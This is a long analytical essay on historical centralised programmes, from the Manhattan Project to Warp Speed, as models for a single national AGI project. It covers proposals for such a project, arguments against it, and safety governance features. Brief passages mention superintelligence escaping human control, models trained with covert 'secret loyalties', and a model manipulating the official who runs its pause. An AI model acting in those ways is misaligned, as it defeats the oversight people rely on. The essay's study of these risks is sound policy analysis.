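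A government can avoid much of the constitutional problem by hiring the researchers. People who receive a security clearance sign secrecy agreements, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced one against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's approval. A national AI project could bind its staff and contractors in the same way, but not a university group that never signed, or a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou that found the same method and chose to publish it, as Joliot did.

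## Who commanded the money, people, facilities and decisions

Groves could enforce silence partly because he controlled the budget that paid the people who knew his secrets, the sites where they worked and the approval of their tasks. Centralised control of this kind consists of power over money, people, facilities and decisions, and an outsider can look for each of the four separately.

Power over money means being able to release funds, refuse them or move them between parts of the work. Power over people means deciding who joins, what they work on and whether they may leave. Power over facilities and materials means being able to build and close sites and get scarce supplies ahead of other users. Power over the main decisions means being able to start the programme, change its course or stop it. An authority that cannot stop the work only sponsors the programme, even if it pays for everything.

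Command differs from ownership, monopoly and coordination. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in thousands of companies and runs none of them, while a wartime government can command a factory it does not own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but nobody commands the chip industry as a whole. Coordination is weaker than command because the parties can ignore it, as editors were free to do with Gregory Breit's wartime review of physics papers. The same tests apply to new bodies such as Washington's Super Intelligence Force or Beijing's Central Science and Technology Commission, whatever their names suggest.

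### Five programmes and their commanders

| Programme | Money | People | Facilities and materials | Start, change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Groves, from Army funds | Groves for soldiers; civilians could resign | Groves, through contractors | Groves and a small committee on methods; the president on use |
| Soviet atomic project | Beria's Special Committee | Beria, including prisoners | Special Committee and First Chief Directorate | Stalin and Beria |
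| Apollo | Congress, year by year | NASA and its contractors; all could resign | NASA and its contractors | NASA on design; the president and Congress on the goal and its end |
| China's bomb programme | The state plan | The state, which assigned jobs | Ministries, on Zhou Enlai's orders | Party leadership |
| Operation Warp Speed | Federal buyers, and the companies themselves | The companies | The companies, with federal help on supplies | The companies on design; the drug regulator on approval |

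The day after Groves took charge in September 1942, Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer, arranged to buy about 1,200 tons of Congolese uranium ore stored on Staten Island. A day later Groves called on Donald Nelson, whose War Production Board decided which war projects got steel, copper and machine tools first. By Groves's account, he brought a letter for Nelson to sign that let the project use AAA, the highest priority rating. Nelson refused, but signed after Groves said he would have to tell the president that the board would not cooperate. When copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge ran short, the Treasury lent the project more than 12,000 tonnes of silver.

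Groves answered to the Military Policy Committee, which consisted of Vannevar Bush, an admiral and a general. He had argued for only three members because he thought a larger group would slow him down. The committee made the biggest technical decisions, such as abandoning the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium. Congress approved the money mostly without knowing its purpose. In February 1944, War Secretary Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders what the money was for, and the leaders agreed to get the funds approved without a public explanation.

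Contractors did most of the work for the Army. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. Groves let the contractors make many technical decisions, which saved him months in at least one case. Physicists in Chicago had designed the first Hanford reactor with about 1,500 channels for uranium. DuPont's engineers added roughly 500 more as a margin for error, which irritated some of the physicists. When reactor poisoning shut the reactor down soon after it started up in September 1944, the extra channels let the operators load enough uranium to overcome the effect.

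Groves's power over people also had limits. The Army planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers but dropped the idea after several of those it most wanted objected. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in late 1944, when it seemed clear that Germany had no bomb. Once the weapon existed, Groves also lost some of his power over decisions. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and President Truman's administration ordered that nobody use it without the president's express authority.

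Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, had fewer such limits. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created the Special Committee and put Beria in charge. The committee set policy, while a new agency called the First Chief Directorate ran the mines, plants and laboratories under Boris Vannikov, the former munitions minister. The committee could take supplies from the rest of the economy because the head of state planning was a member, and Beria's police provided prisoners as construction labour.

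The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, also a member, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the project but removed him from his own institute the following year. Beria was also cautious about the design of the first bomb. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design, but he insisted on copying the American one, which spies had supplied, because it was known to work. The Soviets tested their own design only in 1951.

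When Apollo began, NASA was organised more like a federation. The Houston centre built spacecraft, the Huntsville centre built rockets and the Florida centre launched them, and their directors were used to independence. George Mueller, who took over crewed spaceflight in September 1963, strengthened the programme office in Washington and gave each centre a matching office, so that the person responsible for testing in Washington, for example, had a direct counterpart in Huntsville. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile programme, took charge of the Washington office. Mueller then imposed "all-up" testing, in which the Saturn V rocket used all its stages on its first flight, although Wernher von Braun's engineers in Huntsville had wanted to add them one at a time.

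Apollo had the highest national priority rating from April 1962, much as the bomb project had. But Congress set NASA's budget every year, and for 1964 it gave the agency about $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion it had requested. Mueller's office could tell contractors to redesign parts, but it could not guarantee the programme's funding. In 1970, with the budget shrinking, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

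China's Central Special Commission effectively commanded the bomb programme, though it resembled a coordinating committee. The party leadership set it up in November 1962, after an argument over whether the country could afford to continue with the bomb. Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. The commission did not employ the scientists, most of whom worked for the Second Ministry of Machine Building, but its members ran the ministries whose factories the programme needed, and Zhou's instructions bound them. The state also assigned graduates to their jobs, so a physicist summoned to the weapons institute had no rival offer. In September 1964 the commission discussed whether to test soon or wait, and Mao favoured testing soon.

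None of the four leaders controlled money, people, facilities and decisions without answering to a superior. Groves came close during the war and Beria came closest, but Stalin could have dismissed Beria at any time. It makes more sense to compare the programmes by how far down the hierarchy a single office held all four powers. Groves largely held them in the Manhattan Project. In Apollo, no office below the president and Congress did, and even they did not fully combine them. Apollo still reached the Moon, so a programme can evidently succeed when its leader does not control its money.

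### Operation Warp Speed, a buyer with several sellers

Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up covid-19 vaccines, is harder to classify. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020. The health and defence departments ran it, with Moncef Slaoui, a former drug executive, as chief adviser and Gustave Perna, an Army general, in charge of operations. It backed six main vaccine candidates. Moderna took public money for its trials and factories. Pfizer paid for its own development and accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government had to pay for only if the regulator authorised the vaccine.

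The government therefore controlled its own money but not all the money in the programme. It had considerable power over materials because it could put vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies. Pfizer obtained this help in December 2020 as part of a second order. The government had hardly any power over people. The companies chose the vaccine designs and could drop out. The Food and Drug Administration, another part of the government, decided whether a vaccine could go on the market, and in October 2020 it asked for about two months of follow-up on trial volunteers despite White House resistance. Warp Speed was centralised buying with some command over supplies, and calling it a Manhattan Project for vaccines obscures how much the companies decided.

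Buying from several firms also protects the buyer if some of them fail. If each of n candidates has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With six candidates and a 30% chance for each, that is about 88%. The real vaccine candidates nearly all targeted the same viral protein, so their chances were not independent and the true gain was smaller. Still, the French company Sanofi's candidate ran into a long delay in December 2020, the same month the regulator authorised two others.

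Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed the same arrangement for AI in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Under his plan, the government would define the goal and the tests, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. The goal would be an automated researcher that makes ten years of AI progress in one, and Laye was certain that good coordination could produce it within a year. He credited Warp Speed with RNA vaccines in one year, which overstates its role because Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech had begun designing theirs in January 2020, four months before the programme existed.

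### The case for a single AGI project

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the state should do much more than buy AI, and that a government project is the only sane option among bad ones. He focuses on the period when AI systems begin to automate AI research and progress becomes very fast. Somebody will then have to make decisions such as whether to delay for three months because that might clear up ambiguous safety measurements on the newest system, when China, according to intelligence reports, has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks that ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions and that a start-up under commercial pressure should not make them, though he is not confident that a government would be competent either.

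The project he has in mind would use every available chip and bring together the best scientists of the democracies. Britain would join because of the AI company Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up superintelligence projects of their own. After the dangerous period the companies would return to civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

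This case has four premises: pooling computing power speeds up the work, a single project ends racing between domestic companies, one project is easier to secure than several, and a democratic government is the legitimate holder of so much power. The research organisation Forethought examined most of these in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. Barnett and Scher (2025) are more hostile in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists seven ways an American national project could fail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects that superintelligence, if built soon, would escape human control by default.

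Suppose three companies each hold a third of the West's AI chips. Merging them gives the combined project three times the computing power any of them had. If the computing power behind the best models would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, tripling it brings progress forward by ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8 of a year. If the leading company already had half the chips, the merger only doubles its computing power, and the gain is half a year. The gain comes only once, because the project then has no more domestic rivals to absorb.

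A few months could still matter a lot. Forethought points out that speeding up could even reduce racing, since a country with a longer lead can afford to slow down when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so faster. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less than several competing ones.

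Barnett and Scher's failure modes include an American lead that proves too small, a race that leads to war or sabotage, and technical limits on progress, such as a need for more computing power than the United States has. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, add that a contest to build data centres and power stations would suit China, which plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They would prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo.

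Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that China may lack the chips to respond, and Forethought lists this among the ways its own judgement could be wrong. The speed-up seems likely, but a longer lead over China is much less certain, and so is the government's willingness to use that lead to proceed more cautiously. A government that has justified a merger as the way to beat China will find it politically hard to announce a pause.

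Companies that fear being overtaken by domestic rivals have a reason to cut corners on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that the West may want to use some of its lead to solve safety problems, and that separate companies would have to coordinate to do so. A single project could make that decision on its own. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project but concede that it would leave fewer developers to halt if the government later chose to stop development.

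Forethought thinks the benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. But good regulation of a young field is difficult and may never arrive, as Forethought admits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would happen without a merger. The benefit of centralising is small if the alternative is well-regulated companies, but may be large if the alternative is an unregulated race.

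Another of Barnett and Scher's failure modes is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A single rushed project could cause it as easily as three companies could. Ending the domestic race removes one reason to rush, but the race with China remains.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. Researchers at the secure site he describes would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave their jobs. He also thinks only a state can defend the data centres against physical attack.

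The formula that favoured several vaccine makers counts against having several AI companies. If three companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their weights to a spy, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance of theft stayed below that, even if it were a more tempting target than any one company. This comparison treats all thefts as equal, though the single project would probably have a better model than any of the three companies.

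Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies would have had combined. Forethought distinguishes between thieves with different resources. Better security would keep out many criminals and small states, so centralising might well prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, another of the failures MIRI lists. China has far greater resources and would have an even stronger motive, so the effect on Chinese theft is doubtful. The government could also guard several companies, or require them to guard themselves. Aschenbrenner would answer that no private company will accept such severe restrictions, but a company that wants federal contracts might.

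**Legitimacy.** Aschenbrenner's last and best premise is that democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command the strongest weapons. The American armed forces could already seize power by force, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Nobody proposes to restrain the armed forces by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. The special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed at their first test. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials because, he says, Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. That is only partly right, because Henry Wallace sat on the small group that approved the bomb effort while he was vice-president. His successor, Truman, knew very little about it until he became president.

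Forethought objects that a single project would concentrate power in several ways at once. It would remove the rivals who have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, which would leave the rest of society weaker in comparison. It would also be closer to the president than any of several companies could be. A small group might train "secret loyalties" into the models so that they covertly served that group, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. Rules could require the project to share access, but the project could later abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

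Aschenbrenner's own warning about companies further weakens the argument from old institutions. He warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI systems would by then be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president in command of a government project, since officers who refuse illegal orders can protect a democracy only while they are needed to carry those orders out.

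Barnett and Scher doubt that having several developers would spread power widely, since AI may produce enormous inequality whoever builds it, and would-be tyrants would still have tools such as extortion. Their list of failures includes two opposite failures of governance: someone uses the system to seize power, or officials fear abuse so much that they never use it. The remaining failure is that superintelligence gives its owner no decisive advantage, for instance because other states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

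A national project would have to avoid all seven failures to achieve its aims. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed 48% of the time. Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, and the real risks overlap, so the figure only illustrates how quickly moderate risks add up. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high both for a national project and for today's lightly regulated companies. They see a lower risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors under a national project, but a higher risk of war and of locking in a bad regime. They would rather build the means to halt AI development worldwide.

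Aschenbrenner expects a government project in any case, so he also argues that an early start is better than a chaotic late one. Forethought accepts that an early start would be better if centralisation were certain, but denies that it is certain. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If projects cost the same and share revenue equally, two can survive whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of one. Governments can also be deeply involved through contracts, without a merger. Laye describes a workshop where forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could directly manage AI development on the Cold War model.

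### Seven safety features for a centralised project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how a government that starts a single AGI project could make it less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it should start one. In her scenario, the government would not have to buy the AI companies. Under one reading of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put government orders first, it might be able to take so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act stretches that far.

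Her first feature is information escalation, a set of rules for getting bad news to the top. Technical teams would report on a regular schedule, after each set increase in the project's effective computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the matter to an expert panel, where a stand-in would present their case to keep them anonymous.

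The second is a set of pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. One designated official would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt. Saboteurs might abuse the staff's power to stop runs, so she also offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a separate team quickly reviews the request.

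The third feature, a board with binding authority, would decide when work resumed. At each checkpoint, such as before the project starts training or uses a new model internally, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The board would consist of civilian experts, and Congress would grant its powers by law. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts the board with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised on atomic energy and the use of the bomb. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

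She would give audit and risk monitoring to separate teams. Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether the rules worked. At each checkpoint, the monitors would estimate the probability of catastrophe and leave others to decide whether it was acceptable, so that the wish to proceed did not distort their estimates.

The fifth feature addresses a similar worry. A geopolitics division would track foreign AI programmes independently of the people building AGI, because the builders would have an interest in exaggerating how close a rival was. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious. The division would also prepare for crises, including the theft of model weights and a coup by people inside the project.

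The sixth is a verification project, probably at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, to develop ways to check whether other countries are complying with an agreement to limit AI. It could work with foreign governments, since its methods would be less sensitive than the models. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988, while their governments were still rivals.

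The last is a plan for automated research that limits what AI systems may do in developing their successors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if automation made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so she wants a hard limit on how much research speeds up.

These proposals mostly divide control over decisions. The project's leaders would keep control of the money, staff and computers, and the board would have only its legal authority to restrain them. Forethought asks of any such design what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and an act of Congress is a partial answer at best. The rules are also in tension with the reason for having a project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for systems far beyond today's, so a project that obeyed the rules would have to pause. A government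 that had centralised in order to win a race would be under great pressure to change the rules.

### Owning half without running it

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a different kind of public control in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies and put the shares in a national fund. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough for a 5% dividend to pay every American a little over $1,000 a year.

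The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, seven commissioners to manage the fund. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that they would vote all the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, describes equal representation on the boards, with the power to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

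With half the seats on a board, the government could block a decision but could not make one alone. It would not hire the researchers, buy the chips or choose the next model, so it would lack most of the powers Groves had. Its influence could still go beyond a veto. Many small shareholders never vote, so a holder of half the votes would usually win at a shareholders' meeting. The commissioners would also sit on the boards of all the large AI companies, which might let them coordinate competitors in a way no single company's owner can.

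In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects equally to "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

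That objection has force against the Sanders bill, which gives the commissioners votes so that they will use them. It has less force against a small stake. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that six large companies give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke value those shares at about $800 billion in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. A shareholder with 5% of the votes collects dividends but has little say over which models a company builds. Thierer could answer that a government with $800 billion in AI shares will hesitate to regulate in ways that lower their price, but that concern is about conflicts of interest rather than command.

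Sanders has also sought to give the government power to stop AI development without owning the companies doing it. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relayed an Axios report in December 2026, he planned to reintroduce a bill that would suspend the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a law would give the government the most important part of the power over decisions, while the companies' money, staff and data centres remained entirely private.

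## How programmes were organised around one goal

A leader who controls a programme's money, people, facilities and decisions can still spread them over many purposes, so control alone does not make a programme single-goal. Three tests can detect single-goal organisation: the leaders have written down the end state they want, they and their sponsors agree on how they will know they have reached it, and they refuse to give resources to other goals.

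The hardest test for a programme organised around one goal is refusing resources to other work. Any agency can write a mission statement, but turning down good work makes enemies. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that everything the agency did should be tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Webb wanted the landing to be one part of a wider effort to lead in space. Both men supported Apollo, but only Kennedy wanted the whole agency to serve its goal.

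### One bomb, several ways to make it

Los Alamos meets all three tests fairly well. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber told about 50 of its staff that "the object of the project is to produce a practical military weapon", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A practical weapon had to fit inside an aeroplane, which limited the possible designs. An early plutonium design was 17 feet long, and a B-29 could carry it only if engineers joined the two bomb bays. The test of success was an explosion, which came in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. After the war the laboratory suddenly relaxed because, according to its official record, "the goal had been reached" (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*).

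Los Alamos also set aside work that competed with the fission bomb. At a conference in Berkeley in summer 1942, physicists spent much of their time on Edward Teller's idea for a far more powerful bomb that would fuse deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Los Alamos later built a plant to liquefy deuterium. But the fission bomb was taking up everyone's energy, so after the plant's first successful test in April 1944 the laboratory moved its staff to other problems. It formally suspended the work that September, though a few theorists carried on.

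Many scientists pursued the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, but the programme kept its goal after that reason no longer applied. According to the Department of Energy, Groves and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, agreed in August 1944 that Germany might well surrender by the following summer and that Japan would then be the probable target. The written goal was a working bomb, so it did not need revising when the likely target changed. This kept the programme steady, but it also meant that the programme could reach its goal without anyone asking whether the bomb was still needed.

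The American atomic bomb programme pursued its single goal by several methods at once. By May 1942 there were three candidate ways of separating uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation. A fourth route used a reactor to make plutonium. No favourite had emerged, and the Nuclear Museum describes one of James Conant's options as a "Napoleonic" programme on all fronts, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. On 23 May the committee he met recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. The laboratories competed keenly. That autumn, according to Atomic Archive, the committee in charge considered backing only Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant talked it out of the idea.

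The project soon dropped the centrifuge. It eventually combined the remaining uranium enrichment methods into one production line at Oak Ridge, where one plant fed partly enriched uranium to another that used a different method.

The designers also had two ways to set off the material, implosion and a gun that would fire one piece of it into another. Guns were the familiar technology, so Los Alamos at first treated implosion as a backup. But the plutonium gun was difficult because if the pieces came together too slowly, stray neutrons would start the reaction early and the bomb would fizzle. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's history that the Federation of American Scientists put online, gives the necessary speed as 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit for guns.

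In the summer of 1944 the laboratory measured plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor and found too much plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. No practical gun could bring the plutonium together fast enough to keep those neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early. On 17 July the project stopped work on the plutonium gun, although DuPont was already building the plutonium plant at Hanford. Hawkins and colleagues write that no experimental result at the time gave good reason to believe that any plutonium bomb was possible.

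Robert Oppenheimer responded by rebuilding the laboratory around implosion. The Department of Energy dates the reorganisation to July, and the laboratory's own history dates it to August, by which time the new structure was in place. Robert Bacher's new G Division studied the physics of implosion and designed the core, and George Kistiakowsky's new X Division developed the explosives. They took whole groups from the old experimental physics and ordnance divisions, and the theorists and chemists came to see themselves as serving the implosion programme. In March 1945 a "Cowpuncher Committee" began to supervise the schedule. In April the laboratory froze the design and abandoned its alternatives, while a group at the California Institute of Technology kept working on a standby version.

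Los Alamos had thoroughly proved the high-velocity gun before abandoning it, and its chemists had nearly reached the extreme purity the gun required. This progress did not justify continuing, because the goal was a bomb and the gun was only one way to make it. Los Alamos kept the uranium gun as a backup. On 7 August 1944 Groves promised Marshall a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and the team on the Pacific island of Tinian had one ready for combat on 2 August.

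### Apollo's deadline chooses a route

Kennedy's goal for Apollo defined what would count as success and set a deadline, which NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous* quotes as "before this decade is out". He did not say how to get to the Moon, and NASA managers considered three ways. A giant rocket called Nova could send a large spacecraft straight to the Moon, where all of it would land and take off again. Smaller rockets could lift the parts of that spacecraft into Earth orbit for assembly. Or a single Saturn V could send a main craft and a small lander into orbit around the Moon, and the lander would go down, come back up and rejoin the main craft.

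John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous against heavy resistance. His committee reported in October 1961 that the method's main advantage was a marked reduction in the weight that had to escape Earth's gravity (Alessi, *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*). The lander was light because the fuel and heat shield for the journey home stayed in lunar orbit. But nobody had yet joined two spacecraft even in Earth orbit, and astronauts who failed to do it near the Moon would have no hope of rescue.

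The deadline was a major reason for rejecting the alternatives. Most engineers thought that Nova and a large lander would take too long to develop for any landing before 1970, according to The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous*. Wernher von Braun's centre had favoured assembly in Earth orbit, but on 7 June 1962 he endorsed Houbolt's method, mainly because it offered the best chance of success within the decade. Webb accepted the recommendation on 28 June. That night three officials visited his deputy, Hugh Dryden, in hospital. Dryden had thought the method too risky, but he liked the unanimity within NASA and approved it (Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*). NASA announced the choice on 11 July.

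Without a deadline, assembly in Earth orbit would have had a strong case, because it would have given NASA experience useful for space stations. The deadline narrowed a broad argument about how to explore space to the question of which method would reach the Moon in time. Even so, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting for months.

### Two programmes without a finish line

The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project promised computers that would understand speech, translate between languages and reason over large stores of knowledge. The trade ministry opened a research institute for the project, ICOT, in Tokyo in 1982. The planners committed in advance to logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and to special computers that would do this with many processors at once.

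Over the decade, ICOT focused increasingly on the special computers and their software, and less on its promises about speech and translation. It spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, and built several working machines, some with hundreds of processors. In 1992 it offered its software for free, but few companies took it, partly because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to make special ones a poor investment. ICOT had met much of the part of its goal that engineers could test, but the rest needed a kind of reasoning that nobody knew how to specify. Decades later, computers learned to translate and transcribe speech well, mostly using neural networks trained on huge amounts of data rather than ICOT's method.

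The US agency DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in October 1983, partly in answer to Japan. It promised three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme's managers expected these machines to combine advances in chips, computer design and AI. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road near Denver at walking pace, and it later went faster. But its vision system worked poorly when light and terrain changed, and by the end of the decade DARPA had given up on the vehicle and was putting more of the money into fast parallel computers. Those computers were an achievement, but the programme did not produce the machine intelligence it had planned.

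In the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman credit the programme with significant technical successes and consider machine intelligence a powerful organising principle for related projects. They fault the organisation because this goal did not solve the problem of coordinating the projects, but they find it hard to see how it could have, and they doubt that a better organisation was available.

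Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, blame the state of the science more directly. In their view, DARPA had only a very primitive idea of what general machine intelligence would involve, and wrongly thought an engineering programme could achieve it.

Strategic Computing was also small. Levin and Maas put its spending at about $100 million a year. At their peaks the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP, which in the late 1980s would have been about $20 billion a year, or 200 times as much. Strategic Computing's failure therefore isn't direct evidence of what a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have achieved. Still, it's hard to say what DARPA could have bought with more money. Managers cannot coordinate components that nobody knows how to make, so the state of the science seems the better explanation for most of the failure. The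 vague goal also did damage, because without an agreed test for machine intelligence it was easy to drift towards whatever was working and call that progress.

### When money starts to help

Levin and Maas ask how anyone could tell that AGI is a "Manhattan Project" away. They define a problem's surface area as how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A government can speed up work on a problem with a large surface area by adding money and people, but hiring thousands more barely helps when the surface area is small, because progress then depends on a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs by a few people. They say a field is on the "runway" when a vast increase in money and people could achieve the goal within several years. They suggest that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have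 had a bomb by 1935.

They propose six signs that a field has reached this point, and the history of fission offers a way to try them out.

| Sign | Fission in early 1939 | Fission in mid-1942 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems whose solutions add up to the goal | Very incomplete; nobody had shown that a chain reaction was possible | Nearly complete: produce uranium-235 or plutonium, then assemble it fast enough |
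| A known relation between resources and results | None | Rough; officials predicted six bombs by July 1944, a year too early |
| Progress that depends on capital more than on rare insight | No; the work was small experiments and theory | Largely; the project needed mines, reactors and factories |
| Several approaches to try in parallel | Few | Four ways to get the material |
| Quick feedback from tests | Yes, in the laboratory | Mixed; a full test had to wait for the material |
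| Insiders who behave as if the goal is close | A few physicists, hardly any officials | Officials willing to pay for every method at once |

Most of the signs change as Levin and Maas would predict. AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls the discovery of fission at the end of 1938 "totally unanticipated", so no roadmap existed before then. Hawkins and colleagues write that no large gaps remained in the picture by the Berkeley conference of summer 1942. Feedback is the exception, because it slowed as the work moved from laboratory benches to factories.

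The years in between are some evidence against the strong version of the claim, that money and command help only once the remaining work is known. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, physicists had only part of the data they needed to calculate the best layout for a reactor, so they proposed to measure how uranium absorbed neutrons under reactor-like conditions. Enrico Fermi wanted more money for such experiments than he got. Officials held back partly because they feared the work would produce only power and not a weapon. More money in 1940 would not have produced a bomb that year, but even a modest amount would probably have shown physicists sooner what work remained.

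The 1942 roadmap was also incomplete. In April 1943, after Los Alamos had opened, measurements could still in principle have ruled out an efficient explosion. The government had already decided to build Hanford, but nobody had directly counted the neutrons that plutonium releases when it splits. The laboratory settled that question in July with an almost invisible speck of the metal. A year later, the plutonium gun failed. Levin and Maas allow for unsolved problems on the runway if well-paid experts can confidently be expected to solve them, but in July 1944 implosion looked like a long shot. The project could withstand this setback because the uranium gun would probably work anyway. Having a second way to build a bomb mattered at least as much as having a complete roadmap.

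Levin and Maas care about the runway, the point from which a state could sprint to AGI, because they expect governments to change their behaviour suddenly when they believe they have reached it. A state that has been content to cooperate will reason that if it can sprint, so can its rival, and will start at once even if it is unsure of the science. A government's belief that it had reached the runway could therefore start a race whether or not it was true. Levin and Maas think the scenario would be worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten sprints proved premature.

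In 2020, "Roadmap to a Roadmap" judged that AI research was most likely still approaching the "runway", the stage at which the route to AGI is clear enough for a Manhattan Project-style effort to greatly shorten the time needed. Part of its evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. The paper put a present-day equivalent of the Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year, which it considered effectively beyond private means. The funding evidence is now out of date. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts industry investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion (IFP). By the paper's reasoning, a sudden rise in the funding laboratories seek suggests that they have found useful ways to spend it. But insiders can be wrong, as DARPA was when it launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and a company may build data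 centres to serve paying customers rather than to reach AGI.

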